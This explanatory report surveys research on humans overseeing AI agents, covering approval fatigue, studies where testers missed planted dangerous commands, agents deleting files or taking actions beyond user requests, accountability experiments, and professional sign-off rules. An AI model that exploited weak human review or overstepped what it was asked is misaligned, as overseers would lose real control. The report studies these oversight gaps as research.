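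Researchers studied the weaknesses of the approver's role long before AI agents. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation" showed that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need when the machine fails. Later researchers found that people watch reliable automation less closely, which they called complacency. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for information themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

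Romanchuk and Bondar say that their problem is different, because even a reviewer without that bias cannot check 400 invoices in the time it takes to check 120. Training might make a complacent manager more alert, but it would not give the manager more time.

The best long-run data come from open-source software, where anyone can see the reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people over seven months of 2025, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4 percent in the tenth where they had the most. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. A follow-up on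 related data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect of experience remained after controls for date and the size of the change.

Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation, meaning that reviewers put in less effort after many uneventful reviews. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents improved, approving more of their work would be sensible. Even in the later period, approval was far from automatic. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in a person's early period to 13.5 hours later on. This fits the throughput model, since a growing backlog would lengthen waits, but changes in when people submitted work could also explain it.

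*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found an opposite trend. The share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14 percent by early 2026. Both findings can be true, because more changes may get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. The paper also found that for 40.1 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Whether independent review looks better or worse for agents' work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. The finance manager, who set the agent's goal and approves its payments, is in the same position.

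Raw counts of missing reviews can also mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Only 15.9 percent showed any human participation. But when they compared agents' and people's work within the same projects, human participation was almost identical, at 30.1 and 30.8 percent. Some maintainers may also read a change and accept it without leaving a comment. The content of the comments differed more clearly, as about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes.

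### Approving one action at a time

A person can supervise an agent by reviewing its finished work or by approving its actions as it goes, as the finance manager does with payments. Coding agents provide the most data on approval, because many ask permission before they run a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most commands are harmless. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one ordinary request per session on screen with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

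Anthropic published the study to justify letting the automated checker replace most requests. The testers worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. Commenting on the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down but notes that the checker still missed 11 percent. Still, the effect is large, and research on complacency would predict the decline over a session. Because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, long sessions explain only part of the problem.

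Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Some of that is justified trust, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue as much as confidence.

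Often an approval request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent take any action without asking. In 31 the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks as routine as the request to pay the duplicate invoice did, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

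People do better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action let through 40.3 percent of these overreaching actions, while a model reviewing the actions let through about 46 percent. Unlike in Anthropic's study, human approvers did at least as well as the automated reviewer. One likely reason is that the test depended on what the user had asked for, which people can judge without technical knowledge. The participants also had only 18 plainly worded requests to review.

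Yan had a third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending or deleting. This group did worst, letting through about 60 percent of excessive actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so they still had to decide on those actions one at a time. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

### When review catches errors

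Giving approvers only a few decisions helps, but mostly when they spend enough time on each one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably the time it took to fix the defect, so the figures don't prove that participants would have caught the missed defects with five more minutes.

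Skill and feedback also mattered. The six beginners resolved 16.7 percent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success rate rose from 28 to 51 percent. They caught 12 of 24 defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small and some tasks were much harder than others, but the results suggest that alertness after a failure fades quickly, and that a manager who never learns which approved invoices were wrong has little chance to improve.

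How the work is presented also affects how easy it is to check. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, who were willing to review agents' work if it came as a limited change with a reason for it, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code afterward. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them. An invoice that arrives with its order and a list of recent payments to the same supplier might take one minute to check instead of three. The manager could then check 360 a day, and G/H would fall to 1.1.

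It can also help to ask for approval of a whole plan before the agent has done anything, so that one decision covers many steps. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Some users surely rejected a plan because they had changed their minds about the goal, not because the plan had an error.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument doesn't cover reversible actions, which is reasonable because the approver doesn't have to catch a mistake beforehand if the company can undo it cheaply. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable, so that people know where to focus. Reversibility doesn't increase H, though. A one-day hold on payments would not let the manager check more than 120 invoices a day, but it would give the supplier or a bookkeeper time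 to notice a duplicate before the money left.

The most promising way around the limit is to check results instead of steps. A rule that blocks payments matching an earlier one covers all 400 invoices and would probably stop the duplicate, but it would miss a second copy that the agent had filed under the supplier's other name. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run.

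An approver who reads the agent's steps can still miss its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the agent's step-by-step record long and tiring, and they missed small but important errors. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Better displays may therefore save time without making approvals much more reliable.

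If the manager can't check everything, the choice of what to check matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. For 400 invoices, that would be 157 and 118. The manager could handle the second system but not the first, although a buyer would see no difference in their accuracy scores. A company paying suppliers would want far more than 76 percent reliability, and sampling or making someone answer for whole batches would also change the calculation.

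A company can measure its own approvers without waiting for someone to calibrate τ. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject an agent's proposals. It also recommends planting materially wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect. If approval turns out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy allows. The finance department could slip ten fake duplicates into a week of 2,000 invoices and count how many the manager stops.

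## Who is held responsible at work: experiments, interviews and surveys

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) looked at how many errors managers catch and whether they feel answerable for the ones they miss. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, and three researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave managers documents with planted errors and varied who they said had drafted them. Then they asked the managers to divide up the accountability.

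The researchers wanted to know what happens when a company presents an AI agent as a member of staff. One executive they interviewed described an agent as a peer with a job description and performance targets. The researchers also describe a fictional accounts payable agent called Heath Ledger. It works much like the agent in the duplicate invoice example, but it has a name, monthly performance reviews and a place on the organizational chart.

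### One set of documents, three stories about the author

Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance through a commercial research panel. In an opening survey, 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. About a week later the researchers invited everyone back for the experiment. Of the 857 who took part, 44 failed an attention check, which left 813.

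Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three stories about who had produced the drafts. Some read that they had used an AI tool to produce them. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a human employee. Because the documents were identical across the three groups, any systematic difference in the reviews should come from the story.

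Afterward, the managers could ask for another reviewer. When nothing was at stake, 98 percent of managers in the AI-tool group whose firms had no agents on their charts did so. The researchers then added a stake. A manager who asked for help after catching fewer than half the errors gained three tickets, and one who asked after catching more than half lost three. Finally, the managers divided 100 points to answer the question "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?"

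In the full sample, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to the quality of managers' reviews, their requests for help when something was at stake, or the accountability they took on themselves. Managers in the AI-tool group caught about 41 percent of the errors, and the other two groups caught about the same share.

The figures below show how people divided the points for accountability. They are approximate because some add an estimated effect to a group average, and a few points went to "other".

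| Story about the drafter | Manager | Manager's team | AI system | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool, all managers | 59 | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| AI employee, all managers | 58 | 19 | 17 | 5 |
| Human employee, all managers | 56 | 35 | 0 | 8 |
| AI tool, firms with agents on the chart | 51 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| AI employee, firms with agents on the chart | 42 | 24 | 27 | 5 |

Across all managers, the person reviewing the documents received between 56 and 59 points of accountability in every version of the story, and the team and the AI system together received about 35. When the drafter was human, the team received all 35. So most of the accountability that managers gave to an AI drafter would otherwise have gone to the human team.

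### The managers whose firms list agents on a chart

The experiment's best-known results come from managers who had said that their firms already list AI agents on a chart. In this subgroup, the AI-employee story lowered the score for review quality from 44 to 37 out of 100, a drop of 16 percent. Requests for another reviewer, with the stake attached, rose from 50 to 72 percent, a relative increase of 44 percent. Managers assigned about 9 fewer points of accountability to themselves and about 8 more to the AI system.

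The review score needs some explanation, since people often describe the drop as "16 percent fewer errors caught". The researchers used a measure called F1, which combines *recall*, the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged, with *precision*, the share of flags that pointed to real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a manager flags five passages in documents with ten errors, and four of the flags are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 0.8. Recall, the share of errors caught, is 0.4. F1, which combines the two, is 0.53, and it falls when someone misses more errors or flags more passages that were fine. In the subgroup, both precision and recall got worse, with recall falling from 37 to 30 percent, a relative drop of about 19 percent.

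In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that people who make a mistake with a spreadsheet see it as their own, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve made it. On this view, calling an AI an employee had this effect only where the manager's own company had made the idea believable. The researchers also quote a manager who said of an AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Software can't face consequences, and Wiles and colleagues call the resulting gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible an *accountability wedge*.

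### Reasons to be careful with the subgroup

Chance still decided which managers in this subgroup heard about ALEX-3, so if the drop in review quality is real, the story caused it. But companies were not randomly assigned to put agents on their charts. Those that did were more often very large (31 percent had more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 percent of the others), and their respondents held somewhat less senior jobs. The chart might matter for the reason Wiles gives, or something else about these workplaces might explain the result.

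The subgroup is also small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers belonged to it, that is about 190 people, or just over 60 for each story. The 7-point drop in review quality is 8.4 points worse than the change among other managers, and the standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 1 to 16 points for that difference. The evidence on requests for another reviewer is firmer, with a range of about 8 to 42 points. The evidence on accountability is the weakest, even though accountability bears most directly on who owns an error. Its range just includes zero, and the result is significant only by a looser standard.

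Wiles and colleagues registered their experiment in advance, but according to Heil (2026), in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, the split by organizational chart was not the main comparison they had registered. This matters because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find an effect in some group by chance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could explain the result, and none of these reproduced the whole pattern.

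At firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI-employee story took about 6 points of accountability off the manager and gave about 5.5 more to the AI system. At larger firms it hardly changed either figure. Smaller firms are less likely to have organization charts, so this result is hard to explain if an AI employee needs a credible place on one before managers shift responsibility to it. There may be a good explanation, but the result is a reason not to treat the chart as the only factor.

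The stories also differed in more than the job title. Finance managers in the AI-tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. In the AI-employee group's story, ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Managers might check less because the drafter has a track record or because someone else wrote the draft, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the word "employee". This may not matter much to a company deciding whether to put an agent on its organization chart, since the title usually comes with these other differences.

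Asking for another reviewer was not obviously a bad thing, although Wiles described it to HCAMag as "kicking it down the road" and the newest version of the paper, as Heil recounts, calls it a "hot potato" effect. The subgroup managers caught well under half of the errors on average, and the tickets rewarded people in that position for asking for help. The AI-employee story made these managers' requests match their performance better, because they reviewed less well and were more often right to want a second opinion. A company might reasonably prefer that to managers who review badly and approve the work anyway.

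The benefit of asking for a second review depends on the second reviewer, and the experiment did not include one. If the finance manager passes a doubtful invoice to a colleague who has time to look up past payments, the company may well avoid paying it twice. If the colleague assumes that the manager has already checked, the invoice gets two approvals without anyone examining it. According to Heil, the researchers also point out that asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". A manager worried about blame therefore has a reason to ask even when the second review will add little.

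The paper has changed between versions. The draft of March 13, 2026 is marked preliminary, HCAMag refers to a version from July, and Heil describes a later one subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability". The main numbers have hardly changed, and the drop in errors caught is now 17 percent. The later version adds that managers who reviewed a human employee's work checked more of it themselves and asked for less extra review. In the March draft, the human-employee group did about as well as the AI-tool group overall, so the comparison with human drafts probably depends on which managers and which version one looks at.

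### How the finding spread without the subgroup

Many accounts left out the most important condition. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, described the three groups for Fortune and reported that the AI-employee group found fewer errors and blamed the AI more, as if this applied to everyone. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* did much the same, and also misreported the 23 percent of managers as 23 percent of firms. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes its own researchers' Harvard Business Review article, also left out the condition, attributing an 18 percent fall in errors found to "a study of more than 1,200 managers".

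The effect comes from perhaps 120 people, the subgroup members who heard either the AI-tool or the AI-employee story, but that sentence implies that 1,200 managers took part in the experiment and that the typical one became less careful. The experiment gives a company that doesn't put agents on its org chart almost no reason to think that the AI-employee label makes managers check less.

Fortune also reported that the AI-employee group was more worried about losing their jobs to AI, but in the March draft, the experiment found no significant effect on worries about job security. The opening survey did find that managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate worried more, but that is a correlation, and the leaders of companies planning job cuts may talk about AI differently. Some coverage was more accurate. HCAMag wrote that the label barely mattered for most managers, and Krass, in *Adding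 AI to the Org Chart*, an article for an MIT research initiative, gave the overall result before the subgroup result.

### Explaining a decision that a machine made

The experiment ended before anyone was questioned about a missed error. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who deal with such questions in their jobs. Six were doctors, five were bankers or loan officers, and five worked in management, recruiting, scheduling and restaurants. Each interview took place at the person's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half, and the worker demonstrated the AI system they used.

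These systems were older and simpler than today's agents. They flagged possible abnormalities in medical scans, approved or rejected loans, and assigned shifts. The interviews date from 2024 or earlier, but they are still useful here because Lee and colleagues asked who made each decision, who could change it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. Those questions apply equally to an agent that pays invoices.

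In the hospitals and clinics, the AI was an *assistant* that made suggestions, and the doctor decided and answered for the decision. In the banks it was an *arbiter*. Automated underwriting software approved or rejected the loan, and the banker told the customer the result. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call a person in this position an *explainer-of-record*, the human through whom an institution answers for a decision its software made.

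The bankers often had very little information for explaining the system's decisions. One loan officer said it sometimes returned only "no" or "refer with caution". He described two friends in very similar circumstances who both applied. The system approved one and rejected the other, and he could only tell the second that he didn't know why. Two branch managers talked about customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed something that an experienced banker would have considered, but they had few ways to add it to the file.

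Bankers surely had to pass on other people's decisions before AI, so the position is not entirely new. One branch manager complained that the system did much faster what staff used to do themselves and left them "in the dark" about the reasons. Lee and colleagues call the general problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes although authority over those outcomes has moved partly or fully to the AI.

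The finance manager in the invoice example could have refused the duplicate payment, while the banker couldn't have approved the loan. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the manager has authority without the capacity to check, and the banker has neither. It is therefore fairer to ask the manager to explain the payment than to ask the banker to explain the loan. Still, both have to account for a decision using only the information a screen gave them. The main burden the bankers described was explaining decisions to customers, who don't care how a bank divides its work.

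In the third arrangement, which Lee and colleagues call the *manager* role, everyone was expected to follow the AI's output. Two restaurant workers said that someone came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. A recruiting director, whom nobody had ordered to agree with the software, said that its recommendation was the starting point and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

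This makes the risk lopsided for the person approving an agent's work. A finance manager who holds back a valid invoice may have to justify the delay to an annoyed supplier and perhaps to the head of finance. Approving an invoice takes one click and usually causes no trouble. If the invoice turns out to be a duplicate, the manager can at least point out that the agent recommended paying it. Over hundreds of invoices, this would encourage approval even if the manager had plenty of time to check.

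Sixteen interviews can show how people end up in these positions and experience them, but not how common the positions are. Each role also corresponded mainly to one industry. All five bankers worked with an arbiter, so some of what they described may be due to banking and its customers rather than to the software. Lee and colleagues also heard only the workers' side. A customer might have blamed the bank rather than the banker, and a bank executive might have said that staff had more room to override the system than they realized. The researchers cite a 2026 study of frontline supervisors by Özdemir and colleagues, which found that supervisors also absorb accountability for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

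### What workers and managers report about themselves

Surveys can reach far more people than interviews, but most ask people about their own behavior. The newsletter Confluence (2026) covers one from Glean, a company that sells AI software for workplaces. Glean's research institute and researchers from several universities surveyed 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Of those who used AI, 69 percent admitted to passing along work that they couldn't stand behind. Respondents also said they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, for example by checking it and correcting errors.

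The 69 percent ranges from people who delivered work they could not have explained to people who knowingly passed on something they believed was wrong. A worker who cannot explain a correct spreadsheet formula has done much less harm than one who sends a client a false figure. Glean also has a commercial interest in the subject, but people don't usually exaggerate their own carelessness in surveys, so the true share could be higher.

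Neither Glean's respondents nor Lee's bankers can explain the work, so they might look the same to an angry customer. But the bankers wanted an explanation that the system did not give them, while at least some of Glean's respondents had doubts about the work and passed it on anyway. Those respondents have a much weaker claim that they had no real control. Anyone deciding how to share blame for an agent's error would need to know which of these happened.

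Wiles and colleagues surveyed managers about how they check AI-generated content and tested their checking in an experiment. At firms that list agents on a chart, 66 percent of managers said they review such content more thoroughly, compared with 59 percent at other firms. In the experiment, however, managers at firms with charts scored lower than the others even when they believed the drafts came from an ordinary AI tool (44 compared with 49). The difference could be chance, and the test took place outside their normal work. If the difference is real, a company that relied on its approvers' own reports would misjudge which of them check less carefully.

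Another limit of the survey is that its managers were a fairly senior group from two kinds of department. About 60 percent had graduate degrees, and two thirds were directors, vice presidents or executives. In this group, 23 percent have agents on a chart, and 31 percent say their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. These figures don't show what share of companies do this.

Junior staff may see responsibility for AI errors differently from the executives who bought the software. The Wharton and GBK Collective survey, presented in Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), compares leaders' answers with those of entry- and mid-level employees for the first time in its four years. Asking both groups directly who is to blame for AI errors would show whether leaders place responsibility higher in the organization than their staff do.

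### Feeling responsible and being held responsible

Some managers in the experiment moved accountability off themselves and onto the machine. This doesn't contradict Elish's moral crumple zone, which describes how other people blame the operator, because Wiles and colleagues asked the operators themselves how they would divide accountability. No boss, auditor or supplier took part in the experiment. The interviews come closer to Elish's question, since the bankers reported that customers turned to them, whatever the bankers thought about their own responsibility.

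The same person could feel less responsible for an agent's error and still be blamed for all of it. Suppose the finance manager's company lists its invoice agent on the organizational chart, and the manager responds as the subgroup did. The manager would feel a bit over 40 percent responsible and would check less carefully as a result. When the duplicate payment comes to light, the head of finance can't reprimand the agent and might well blame the manager for the whole error. Companies therefore have a reason to tell managers in advance what they will have to answer for, for instance by naming an owner for each agent, as Wiles and colleagues recommend.

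In all three kinds of evidence, a human reviewer or go-between usually keeps much of the accountability. Managers in the experiment gave themselves the largest share under every label, and in the interviews people remained answerable even when the software decided. The findings differ much more on whether people try to pass accountability on. The experiment found this only in a subgroup, Glean's survey suggests that passing on doubtful work is common, and most of the bankers' complaints were about having too little information to do their part properly.

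None of this evidence measures who lost money or was disciplined. A manager who assigns 27 points to an AI system does not shift 27 percent of the loss to anyone else. Awad and colleagues asked outsiders to assign blame, but for car crashes. A closer test would present the duplicate invoice case to people in the head of finance's position, tell some that a human clerk had prepared the payment and others that an agent had, and ask what should happen to the manager who approved it. Varying how much time the manager had for each invoice would also show whether bosses consider capacity when deciding whom to punish.

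## What a professional's signature commits them to

In many licensed professions, a named person has to sign before work takes effect, and that person has to answer for it whatever tools they used. An engineer who seals the plans for a bridge, for example, can't choose to give some of the accountability to software, as the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment could.

The signer vouches that a competent person takes responsibility for the work. A client or a court can hold the signer to that if the work is wrong, and a regulator can act against the signer's licence even if nobody lost money. According to slides from North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026), the state's engineering board can restrict a licensee's area of practice, require more education or order a new exam. Under the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the engineering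 regulator of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, a member who ignores the regulator's standards may face discipline, but only a court can decide whether the member owes anyone money.

A finance manager who clicks to approve an invoice commits to much less than a professional who signs a document. Unless the manager is a licensed accountant, there is no license for an outside body to revoke.

Professions differ in what the signer must have done before signing. Some rules require control over the work while it was under way, while others require only a check of the result, whoever or whatever produced it. Someone who receives a finished drawing can still check it thoroughly, which satisfies the second kind of rule but not the first. The difference matters with AI agents because they can finish a whole workflow before anyone looks at it.

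### Engineering

US engineers work under a rule called *responsible charge*. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), follows a model licensing law in defining the term as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". The engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must personally make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings afterward, without involvement in the design, does not count. In an ethics case, NSPE uses the term "plan-stamping" for sealing work the engineer had no real part in, and treats it as unethical.

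NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns an experienced environmental engineer, Engineer A, who used one AI tool to draft a report on a contaminant and another, new to the market, to draw up plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions in the plans didn't line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

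The board accepted A's checking of the report but faulted A for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that A acted unethically by sealing the plans without responsible charge over the tool and its output.

The board repeated the rule that reviewing documents afterward is not enough, yet it accepted a report that A had reviewed afterward. It never had to decide whether a thorough check of the plans would have been enough, because A's check was careless. Under NSPE's definition, it would not have been. But the board also compared the AI tool to an engineering intern, whose proposals an engineer may use after setting the constraints and challenging the results. That comparison leaves room for an agent that works in stages. An engineer might fix the loads and materials, approve a layout, and only then let the agent work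 out the details. Handing over the brief and collecting finished plans a day later would be much harder to defend.

Licensing boards have begun to set out what a signature commits a professional to when they use AI. In guidelines from 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires a licensee to control all the data that goes into an AI tool and to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must be able to redo the calculations but doesn't have to, so the tool can still save time. Engineers cannot use AI to take on a type of project they have no competence in. Minnesota's rule has a similar aim. The state explains that the signer is the person whose skill and judgment the document embodies, and that this person takes responsibility for its accuracy.

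Some rules do not require the professional to have controlled the work. One provision of Utah's statute on seals, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires licensees to thoroughly review their portion of a plan and make any necessary corrections before submission. Florida lets an engineer reuse plans that another engineer has already sealed, but under the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work*, the calculations, site visits and research behind them must be on paper and available on demand. Both provisions presumably assume that a human engineer did the earlier work, but they suggest that a profession might require someone who adopts an agent's finished plans to do much more than look at the drawings.

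PEGNL allows the fewest excuses. It says software with engineering principles built in "cannot be used as a defense" in disciplinary proceedings. When nobody can inspect a tool's internal logic, as with most products built on language models, the engineer must compensate with more oversight and an independent review. PEGNL also requires members to tell clients when AI materially influenced a deliverable, whereas NSPE's board found good reasons to do so but no general duty.

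Licensing boards are unlikely to agree soon, and in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the newsletter of the national council of licensing boards, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, warns investigators to expect inconsistent guidance. She wants them to ask whether AI was the right tool, used in the right way, under proper oversight, by a licensee who accepts full responsibility. She also advises firms to start by using AI for scheduling and summaries before using it on anything that needs a seal.

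### Auditing

Audits of US public companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can fine firms and individuals and bar them from this work. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for it and for supervising the team. Supervisors must explain the purpose of each task, have team members report significant problems, and review their work. The standard requires the partner to control the audit but lets them share supervision with other senior staff. The amount of supervision depends on the risks and each team member's ability.

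The PCAOB requires more detailed records than most engineers' rules do. Under AS 1215, the audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who performed the work, who reviewed it, and when. An oral explanation alone can't make up for something missing from the file.

Suppose the company in the invoice example has an external auditor who uses an agent to search a year's payments for duplicates. "Who performed the work" refers to a person, so it is most naturally read to mean the staff member who ran the agent, with the agent as a tool. That person would have to show which records the agent searched and how it handled near matches, such as one supplier listed under two names. If the agent mistyped invoice numbers, as happened in the company's own process, a file that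 recorded only "no duplicates found" would be useless to the next auditor and to the partner.

Auditors have an advantage over engineers because they have always signed for more transactions than they examined. An audit report offers reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and auditors usually get there by testing samples and the company's own checks. One missed duplicate wouldn't make the report false. The audit firm signs the report in its own name, and the PCAOB requires the firm to file a form naming the partner, so the record identifies both the firm, which has the money, and the partner, whose career is at risk.

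### Law

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have, or will probably have, evidence behind them. The lawyer must base this on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If the certification is false, the court can sanction the lawyer, no matter who wrote the first draft, and the law firm normally shares responsibility. The court can't fine the client for bad legal arguments if the client is represented by a lawyer.

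Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, which most states follow in some form, requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyers they supervise act in line with the lawyers' own obligations. The rule predates AI agents and covers paralegals, investigators and outside contractors. It requires some control over their work, but less than responsible charge does.

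In July 2024 the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must review and correct AI output, including citations, before filing it in court. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using a tool to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if they have compared its summaries with the originals on a smaller subset and found them accurate. Auditors work in a similar way. The opinion is one of the few places where a profession has accepted in writing that its members can take responsibility for AI work without checking all of it.

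State bars have since begun to address AI agents. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) concludes that lawyers' existing duties apply to AI, which creates no new ones, and that lawyers remain fully responsible. The opinion includes agentic tools, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) covers agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's website, and notes that once these agents have a goal, they can create further agents without human input. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the opinion's answer on whether lawyers may use them is "Yes, qualified."

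The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes into the most detail. It requires a lawyer to review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and forbids letting an AI system file anything or speak to the court by itself. The more autonomy a system has, the more closely the lawyer must supervise it. A lawyer who let an agent draft a brief overnight and checked it carefully in the morning would seem to meet the review requirement. But the guidance also requires the lawyer to keep control of strategy. If the agent chose which arguments to make and which to drop, the lawyer would have to reconsider those decisions as well as proofread the brief.

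The same state bar committee approved proposed changes to the binding rules on March 13, 2026, according to Butler (2026), in *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*. A new comment would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, objects that the draft never mentions agents. He argues that if "output" means the final product, errors in the agent's intermediate steps may go unseen, and that if it means every step, the lawyer has to redo the work and the agent saves nothing. Stephens works for a legal technology company that would benefit from lighter rules.

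His dilemma is real for only some tasks. Suppose an agent writes a brief that cites 30 cases, and a lawyer needs ten minutes to look up each one. The lawyer could check in five hours whether every case exists and supports the point, without knowing how the agent found them. Now suppose the agent goes through 10,000 documents and hands over the 50 it considers relevant. Checking the 50 wouldn't uncover a crucial email among the other 9,950, and reading those at a minute each would take about 166 hours. For that task the lawyer needs something like the ABA's test on a subset, which has to include documents that the agent rejected.

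### The Linux kernel

Most software developers have no licence to lose, but the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has had a sign-off rule for two decades. Each proposed change carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and names a person. By adding this line, the contributor certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under an open-source licence. The certificate covers where the code came from but does not cover whether it works.

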